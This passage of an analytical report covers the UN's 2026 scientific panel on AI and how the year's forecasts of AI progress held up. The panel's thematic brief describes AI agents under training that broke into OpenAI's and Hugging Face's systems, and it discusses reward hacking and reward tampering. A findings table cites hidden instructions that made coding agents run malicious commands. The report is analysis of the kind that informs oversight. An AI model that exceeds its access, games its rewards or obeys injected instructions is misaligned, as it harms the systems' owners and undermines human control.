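| Selection | After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints the members. |
| Leadership | Members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. |
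| Publications | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when the panel thinks they are necessary |
| Content | Existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Reports should be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates disclose them when nominated, and members keep their disclosures up to date. |
| Contact with governments | The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. |
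| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which the UN makes public |
| Review | The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangement during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. |

Governments have no power to approve or amend the panel's text. This is the greatest difference from the IPCC, where governments approve the summary line by line. The resolution also doesn't specify how members should draft a report, who should review it or what happens when members disagree. It doesn't require them to record disagreements, but they chose to do so, and in their first report they describe their mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements.

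### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them with the UN agencies for telecommunications (ITU) and for education and science (UNESCO). On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed everyone on Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

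The US had asked for the recorded vote. It argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Ukraine objected more narrowly to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote, according to the UN record of the meeting.

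The US objection is hard to reconcile with the UN General Assembly's adoption of resolution 79/325 without a vote in August. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the US cast the only vote against an unrelated resolution at the same meeting, so it was willing to oppose a resolution alone. The US position on the panel therefore probably hardened over the following six months. The February vote came nine days after the Safety Report appeared without US backing.

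Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the panel despite the vote. They serve in a personal capacity, so the US government cannot instruct them. The US, China and Germany each have two members, the maximum, and the other 34 members each come from a different country. Eight members are from Africa. By contrast, nearly all the writers on the 2026 Safety Report had affiliations in Europe or North America.

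### The Preliminary Report

Members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Over the next three months they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on content. The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July. Members describe it as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation is still to come. By contrast, IPCC drafts go through two rounds of outside review before publication.

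The United Nations report has 58 pages and covers seven domains.

| Domain | A main finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science, advances and trajectories | AI is improving faster than people's ability to test it. | Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems. |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable benefits where local services can make use of them. | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and an existing care network provided treatment. |
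| Economy | Productivity gains require investment in skills, data and new ways of working. | Factories had electricity for decades before clear productivity gains appeared. |
| Security, systems and environment | AI agents can attack computer systems and are themselves open to attack. | Hidden instructions made coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. |
| Human rights, information and democracy | AI can persuade people on a large scale, whether or not its claims are true. | Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive. |
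| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI works poorly in most languages and increases some risks to children. | A system translating into Tigrinya turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". |
| Governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few measure whether they work. | Some count only inputs, such as money spent. |

A recurring argument is that access to AI is not enough to benefit from it. In one experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those whose AI tutor gave hints and guided them step by step did 127% better. On a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had worked without AI, while the tutor's design reduced this harm. Counting only how many schools have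 AI would not show these differences.

The panel's breadth matters because the 2026 Safety Report dropped several subjects, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. The panel has taken up bias and privacy, but it gives the environment only one bullet point in its findings and one entry in its list of evidence gaps. The 2025 Safety Report gave the subject about 11 pages. The panel has said that it may publish a brief on AI and the environment, but until it does, governments are getting less analysis of the subject than they did in 2025.

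### What the members agreed to

In a disclaimer, the panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

The disclaimer is reasonable, since 40 people could hardly agree on every sentence in three months. But it applies to the report as a whole, so readers can't tell whether all 40 members supported a particular finding or only 25 did. The report has no notes of dissent like the two in the interim Safety Report, and no confidence levels like the IPCC's. It is therefore safest to treat the report as a text the members were willing to publish together, and to judge each finding by the studies behind it.

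The panel also lists examples of questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how much AI increases the risk that non-state groups will create pandemics
- how much energy, water and other resources AI uses over its full life cycle
- what effects the global AI supply chain has, from mining to discarded hardware
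- whether governance instruments work
- how AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on society

The list does not include the future pace of AI progress or the likelihood of losing control of AI, though both are at least as uncertain as the effects on jobs.

### Where the report records disagreement

The panel does this best for economic forecasts. In low estimates, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, over ten years. In intermediate estimates, it raises gross domestic product by 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while workers' share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. The panel also explains that the forecasts differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and whether it will create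 new kinds of work.

It is less careful with a survey it uses to anchor this range, evidently the one by Karger and colleagues. In the main text, the median economist expects AI to contribute about 1.2% a year to total factor productivity by 2030. In a footnote, the same 1.2% is the overall growth of total factor productivity, which would include growth unrelated to AI. The footnote is probably right, because the survey asked about overall growth as well as growth in each AI scenario. AI's contribution would then be smaller than the main text suggests.

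The footnote adds that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". That fairly summarises why the economists' growth forecasts differed, but not the wider debate, in which AI researchers disagree by decades about how soon AI will match people.

The panel contrasts two findings on jobs. In the US, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The results may differ because the studies looked at different people, since the US figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations. The panel's later statement that current research allows no clear conclusion about jobs is therefore better supported than its earlier claim that the contrast is evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different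 institutions.

The panel treats disputed elections similarly. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after allegations of digital interference. The panel notes that the online platform's role is still disputed, and that experts disagree about whether such cases involve AI interference.

### Where contested claims appear as fact

By contrast, the summary that opens the section on AI science describes a field advancing from today's reasoning models towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". A list of future developments then places self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. The panel gives no dates or probabilities for these developments and does not mention that experts disagree about them.

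The panel describes the trajectories as "possible" in the list's heading and warns that shortages of energy and good data hamper steady progress. Elsewhere in the report, members write only that "some forecasters" expect AI's help with programming to speed up AI development. But readers who see only the summary will miss these qualifications. In a news report on the day of publication, Le Poidevin wrote that the panel "foresees" self-improving AI.

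The panel could compare the range of numbers that economists had already published, but forecasts of self-improving AI are harder to compare. Still, the panel could have said in one sentence that many researchers expect serious obstacles, and the interviews by Field and colleagues would have supported this.

Haste probably explains some of the unevenness. For example, according to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but in the section on the economy the comparison is with 1940 and applies only to the US. Neither error changes a conclusion, but outside reviewers would probably have caught both.

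### The Geneva dialogue

The panel had to finish quickly because the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and other groups discuss international cooperation on AI. It includes a presentation of the panel's report but has no power to adopt binding rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. More than 30 panel members were due to attend the Geneva meeting.

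Delegates had five days to read the report before the meeting. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Many delegations probably relied on the summary alone.

The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, but the people presenting its work were less restrained. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In the panel's press release, co-chair Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Guterres is free to urge action, and Ressa may hold any personal view, but readers may easily mistake a co-chair's verdict in the panel's own press release for one of its findings.

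### The first thematic brief

In July the panel named several possible subjects for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. On 21 September it instead published a brief about a security incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks had broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the individual steps.

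The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* separates what happened from what might happen next. Panel members based their account of the events on disclosures by the two companies and an independent investigation by METR. They then drew on wider research to explain how training can lead to such behaviour. An agent may find an unintended way to score well (reward hacking) or interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). The members also considered how the same mechanisms could do more damage in more capable agents.

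Members defined a severe loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and gave no probability or date for one. They concluded only that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. They noted that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. This approach is much better than the July report's treatment of self-improving systems, because readers can accept the account of the incident without accepting any forecast.

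The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is more dramatic. It gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but puts more weight on the "more insidious and grave concern" that training can give agents goals of their own. It also declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which one incident, even a serious one, cannot establish.

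The brief contains options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, but makes no recommendations. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates while keeping earlier versions available. That is a sensible way to publish quickly, provided that members correct the text. The Council on Foreign Relations had pointed out in June that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

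### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had misread the incident. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They argued that OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also argued that the panel's focus on alignment and loss of control drew attention away from the company. Salvaggio had made a similar complaint in July about the panel's definition of AI.

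Tucker and colleagues are right about some of the panel's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it then writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit their group, which attributes a motive to them.

Their charge that the panel ignored the company is weaker. The same disclaimer traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The brief also discusses making companies legally liable, though it lists difficulties such as proving what caused the harm and covering losses too large for one firm to pay. Tucker and colleagues reply that liability for corporate misconduct is already reason enough to act and doesn't depend on a disputed theory about catastrophe. That may be true for this incident. But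 the panel wanted to know whether better security would contain a more capable agent, and a court case could establish who should pay without answering that question.

They also ask why the panel chose this case first. The obvious answer is that the incident was major news and the evidence was unusually good. But loss of control is also a risk that Bengio has publicly warned about, and the panel has not explained how it picks its topics. Publishing a short list of criteria would make it easier to dismiss the suspicion that his concerns influenced the choice.

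### How independent is the panel?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment, published on 10 June, three weeks before the Preliminary Report, Oweke points out that the IPCC balances scientific credibility against political legitimacy through detailed rules set by an assembly of governments. The UN panel started with almost no such rules, because governments could not agree on them and adopted a vague resolution instead. Its co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore both write and apply the rules.

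Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay independent of industry. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, some of which have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. But four people cannot control a panel of 40, and they know things about advanced systems that outsiders do not. The greater weakness is that the resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not require the disclosures to be published, although donations must be public.

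The panel's independence from the UN itself is a less obvious problem. UN agencies compete for funding and for responsibility over AI, so governments wanted them to provide only administrative and logistical help. According to the September press release, however, the panel's secretariat also provides "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", though it does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review the findings. Governments were also unwilling to put the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge of the secretariat, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from other UN bodies. There is no public evidence that UN staff have changed a finding.

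Funding is another weak point. The panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without whose support it could not have done its work. Reliance on voluntary contributions had already caused problems for the Global Partnership on AI.

Oweke wrote that the panel would need to be open about its procedures and include diverse perspectives. The Preliminary Report partly meets these requirements. It names the donors and the secretariat's staff and covers subjects that matter to developing countries, but it does not set out how members settle disputes or who reviews their drafts. In October, Tucker and colleagues were still complaining that the panel was opaque.

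### A universal panel beside a smaller one

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints the writers** | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair |
| **Scope** | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| **Latest full report** | 58 pages, July 2026 | 220 pages, February 2026 |
| **Dissent** | No published procedure | Members of the advisory panel may add notes |

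One argument for a universal body is that it would include countries missing from other discussions of AI governance. The United Nations report cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major ones. Guterres has said that the panel should let every state take part on an equal footing, whatever its technical capacity. A government without its own AI institute can also cite the panel's findings instead of relying on an assessment that the British government commissioned.

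Wider membership may improve the science too. Most studies of AI's economic effects cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, but two-thirds of the world's workers live outside those countries. Safeguards built for English speakers may miss an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A panel with members from Uganda and Ethiopia is more likely to notice such a problem.

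Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) expected the membership rules on geographical and gender balance to make representation fairer but not fully equitable. It also warned that holding the dialogues in Geneva and New York would create travel costs and visa problems for some participants.

The smaller Safety Report can examine fewer subjects in much greater depth, and its team does not need to satisfy 193 governments. The UN panel already depends on it, citing the 2026 Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the shortcomings of current governance. Using existing work saves time, and Pouget and colleagues had recommended something similar. But because one report draws on the other and Bengio leads both, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

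### The 2027 report

The panel calls its July report preliminary and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. That report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May. Members will have about ten months to prepare it, compared with three for the July report, which should leave time for outside review. The panel does not appear to have published an outline or an exact release date as of early December 2026.

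More will depend on this report than on the first. The co-chairs of the New York dialogue must hold talks for governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when member states may also decide whether the panel should continue. The current members' terms run until February 2029.

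## What the 2026 reports said about AI progress to 2030, and how it has held up

In 2026 the OECD, the International AI Safety Report, the UK government, the UN scientific panel and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study each described where AI might be heading. AI changed so much during the year that readers can already check some of their statements against what happened.

| Body | Published | Form | Main statement |
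|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | February | Four scenarios with task lengths and capability scores | Anything from a plateau at 2025 levels to AI that broadly surpasses people is plausible by 2030 |
| International AI Safety Report | February | Three possible paths, with forecasts from other bodies | Progress could slow or level off, continue or accelerate dramatically |
| UK government | June | Five scenarios on three technical paths | AI will keep improving, but at an uncertain rate |
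| UN panel | July | List of short-, medium- and long-term developments | AI is moving towards networks of agents and eventually self-improving systems |
| One Hundred Year Study | November | 12 takeaways | Building ever larger models is reaching its limits |

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence available up to October 2025. They reviewed the research, interviewed AI experts and took comments from government delegates. With standard foresight methods, such as mapping what drives progress and testing assumptions about each driver, they built four scenarios for mid-2030:

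- **Progress stalls.** AI levels off soon after 2025. Systems can do many tasks that take people hours, but they need detailed instructions and checking, and they still invent facts.
- **Progress slows.** Systems become useful assistants for well-defined computer tasks that take people hours or days. People still define the tasks and review important decisions.
- **Progress continues.** AI advances as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. Systems carry out month-long digital projects with only general direction.
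- **Progress accelerates.** Systems match or surpass people at most or all mental tasks, and can revise their own broad goals. Robots still lag behind people in most jobs.

Each scenario has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, and antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s. Computer chips improved steadily for five decades, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate.

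Hobbs and colleagues also gave each scenario hypothetical scores on the OECD's nine capability scales, where 5 is human level. If progress stalls, every score stays at 2 or 3. If it slows, language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition each gain one level. If it continues, six abilities reach level 4, but social interaction and the two robotic abilities reach only 3. If it accelerates, the robotic abilities reach 4 and all the others reach 5.

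These scores assume that each ability keeps improving at roughly its present rate relative to the others. Eight variants drop that assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become much more creative but still cannot retain what they learn after training. In "Digital-Only AI", they do well at computer tasks while robots barely improve.

Which scenario comes true depends on several questions that experts cannot yet answer. One is whether models trained with far more computing power would be much more useful. The computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could train a model with 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used by 2030, when electricity would begin to limit further growth. Another question is whether training models to reason in mathematics and programming, where a computer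 can check the answers, will also make them better at other work. AI systems might also speed up AI research, unless shortages of computing power or new ideas hold it back.

### How trends became task lengths

To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's time horizons to mid-2030. Past horizons for software work had doubled about every seven months. The four scenarios treat that rate differently:

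- If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops.
- If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- If it continues, the doubling time stays the same.
- If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The table gives the resulting horizons at a 50% success rate.

| Type of task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
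| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Mathematical reasoning | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Scientific reasoning | 1 day | Over 1 month | 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Navigating websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month |
| Simulated robotics | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over 1 month |
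| Driving without intervention | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The scientific reasoning row appears to contain a mistake, because it lists longer tasks under slower progress than under continued progress. The 24-day figure is also in 24-hour days. The 57 months from October 2025 to July 2030 allow slightly more than eight doublings, which would turn a two-hour horizon into about 570 hours, or 24 full days. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than three months for such a task, but the scenario's description gives roughly one month.

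Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the projections. For computer use, the 2030 horizon falls from over a month to three hours if each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. Hobbs and colleagues present the figures as illustrations of each scenario, and they are best read that way.

### Why the OECD gave no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues wrote that uncertainty made it difficult to forecast accurately or assign likelihoods. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress.

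When asked what they expected in 2030, these experts described abilities that matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, a leaning that the four scenarios alone do not show. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even in several decades.

The scenarios can also follow one another. AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, or progress slowly to 2030 and reach human level decades later.

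### What the other four bodies said

Bengio and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion in the International AI Safety Report that same month, using other people's scenarios and forecasts rather than their own estimates.

Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) four months later. Its scenarios replaced a set that the office had developed in 2023 but published only in April 2025. For that first set, the office drew on more than 70 experts, identified five major uncertainties and described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative.

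The 2026 edition uses the same method and adds the effect of AI on jobs as a sixth uncertainty. Its three paths differ in the rate of technical progress, and the other uncertainties determine what happens on each.

| Technical progress by 2030 | AI compared with people | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Better at a minority of mental tasks | *Slow Burn*: limited adoption and little disruption. *Open Frontier*: wide adoption, with harms that are hard to contain |
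| Continues | Matches most people at most mental tasks | *Augmented Growth*: people stay involved and the economy booms. *Transformation Economy*: many people lose their jobs and profits go mostly abroad |
| Takes off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | *Take-Off*: strong growth, but severe risks from systems that do not act as intended |

Experts chose the original scenarios for their variety, so the number of scenarios on each path doesn't indicate how likely that path is. All five assume that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can test policies against them.

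The Government Office for Science report excludes likelihoods from its scope, but some of its key findings include them. It concludes that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. It also has no scenario in which progress stops altogether, although the OECD had considered that plausible four months earlier.

The UN panel's list has no dates, so a reader in 2030 could not use it to tell whether AI had progressed faster or slower than the panel expected.

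Stanford's One Hundred Year Study published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream* (Stanford HAI), on 10 November. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired the 12-member panel. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling, or training models with ever more data and computing power. It thinks that developers are running short of good new data and that the computing power for the largest models costs too much. It expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

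The panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". It found no sign of AI's impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, despite more investment than in earlier technology booms.

The agreement between some of these bodies is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share people and sources. Hobbs and colleagues thanked Bengio and several writers of the Safety Report for their input, and the Safety Report then used the OECD's scenarios. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. The British scenarios cite the Safety Report, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps run that report's secretariat, worked on the scenarios. The Stanford panel, part of a separate and much older series, most clearly expects a familiar source of progress to weaken.

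### Time horizons at 50% success

METR's November 2026 update is the most direct test of the OECD's numbers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success.

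The OECD did not publish values for 2026, but its assumptions imply them. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted from METR's evaluation. Starting there, with a first doubling of seven months, the four scenarios lead to these horizons 15 months later:

| Scenario or measurement | 50% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About 4½ hours |
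| Progress slows | About 8 hours |
| Progress continues | About 10 hours |
| Progress accelerates | About 11 hours |
| METR's measurement | Up to 27 hours |

Progress was therefore faster than in any of the four scenarios. Even in the "accelerates" scenario, the doubling time does not fall to about 3.6 months until 2028. The measured horizon is also more than half of the two days that the "slows" scenario projects for mid-2030, so one more doubling would take it past two days.

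Other measurements show a similar trend. The Government Office for Science cites a rise in AI time horizons from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. Part of that rise may have been unusually easy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This cannot explain the growth since GPT-5, however, because GPT-5's horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

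The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so a 12-hour horizon depended heavily on extrapolation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but changed those of earlier models less. The harder tasks METR introduced in November were partly meant to make horizon estimates more reliable, but they also make old and new results harder to compare.

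ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the November figure were 2.3 times too long, the true horizon would be about 12 hours, still slightly above the OECD's fastest path.

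### Time horizons at 80% success

A system that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who cannot easily check its work. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which implies a doubling about every three months, although METR had revised its set of tasks since the earlier measurement. Doubling every seven months would have given about one hour.

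In 2025, a commenter on tdo's post thought the 25-minute result was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. *AI 2027*'s faster trend line showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. AI had not reached four hours by then, but was most of the way there five months later.

AI that succeeds on tests does not necessarily succeed at work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that AI handled inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

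If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would still reach the same horizons as the tests, but about 18 months later at METR's recent rate. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, test results could match the OECD's fastest scenario while useful work follows a slower one.

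METR found a similar weakness in work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises coverage of two experiments. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models were improving, and METR rated their test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

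### The mathematical results of the autumn

AI progressed even faster in mathematics than in software. Under the "slows" scenario, AI would reach researcher-level reasoning in mathematics by 2030. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

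In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Only 16 months earlier, a gold medal at the school-level olympiad had surprised most forecasters.

Hobbs and colleagues expected progress to be fastest in mathematics, because developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The results rule out an early plateau in mathematical reasoning, but they are therefore weaker evidence about whether AI will improve as quickly at managing people or choosing a research direction. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof does not show that AI can run a research project of that kind alone.

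### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The "accelerates" scenario depends partly on AI helping to build better AI. Leading companies' own evidence on this conflicts.

In October, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment. That explanation fits poorly with the Stanford panel's view that scaling is reaching its limits, at least for a company that can afford to scale.

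Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without making overall progress faster than before, for instance if improvements were becoming harder to find. The situation may also have changed since October. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and executives have reasons to describe their company's technology favourably.

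In an outside assessment of Anthropic, METR found a clearer acceleration. It concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

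Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A factor of 1.3, the low end of the range, would be a modest change, but a factor of three would fit three years of progress at the earlier pace into one.

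### Which scenarios the evidence has weakened

The OECD's "progress stalls" scenario is no longer credible for software or mathematics, because AI did not level off soon after 2025. A later plateau is still possible, and the Stanford panel's concerns about data and cost are reasons to take it seriously.

The "Progress slows" scenario has lost most of its support for tasks with checkable answers, where AI has nearly reached or already passed the level it describes for 2030. It still reasonably describes both work that depends on judgement and some everyday work inside AI companies. METR's tests do not cover robots, so their results give no reason to abandon the scenario for physical tasks.

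The "Progress continues" scenario underestimated AI progress in software and mathematics in 2026, but it may still prove right for 2030 if growth slows. The OECD's experts reasonably expected progress between "slows" and "continues" based on the evidence they had in October 2025, but they would probably need to choose a faster range now.

"Progress accelerates" has gained the most support. Time horizons have grown faster than the scenario assumed, and METR found signs of its main mechanism at Anthropic. But the scenario requires AI to match people at almost all mental work, including continual learning and complex social situations. Rapid gains in programming and mathematics do not establish that, and Google DeepMind's October measurements are evidence against a general speed-up across the industry.

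The variants of the OECD's scenarios may prove more useful than its four main scenarios. In the 2026 evidence, AI is exceptionally strong where computers can check its answers and weaker elsewhere, and none of the main scenarios centers on that contrast. The "AI as a Narrow Tool" variant does, but Hobbs and colleagues attached it to stalled progress and assumed much smaller gains.

### How quickly a report ages

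Time horizons that double every seven months grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year, while those that double every 3.6 months grow by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar calculation but warned that METR measures coding, which AI companies focus on.

| Age of the evidence | Example | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
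|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | The OECD paper on publication | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | An annual report when its successor appears, even with no delay in publication | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | The 2026 Safety Report at the June 2027 summit | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 5 years | The interval between Stanford's reports | 380 times | About 100,000 times |

Neither rate can be counted on to last five years. The last row shows why a five-year series cannot track current abilities, and the Stanford panel told readers the report would be "out of date by the time you read it".

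Even professionals who work with these measurements misjudge the pace. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR revisited month-old predictions for 2026 and found that those for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

Writers of an annual report can make outdated figures less misleading by stating when they were measured and how fast they were changing. If a report gives a time horizon as "two hours in August 2025, doubling every four to seven months" rather than just "two hours", readers can roughly correct it themselves. Writers could also refer readers to METR's regularly updated page for the latest figure and use the report for findings that last longer, such as why success on tests may not carry over to real work. The Safety Report's key updates also help, as long as they continue.

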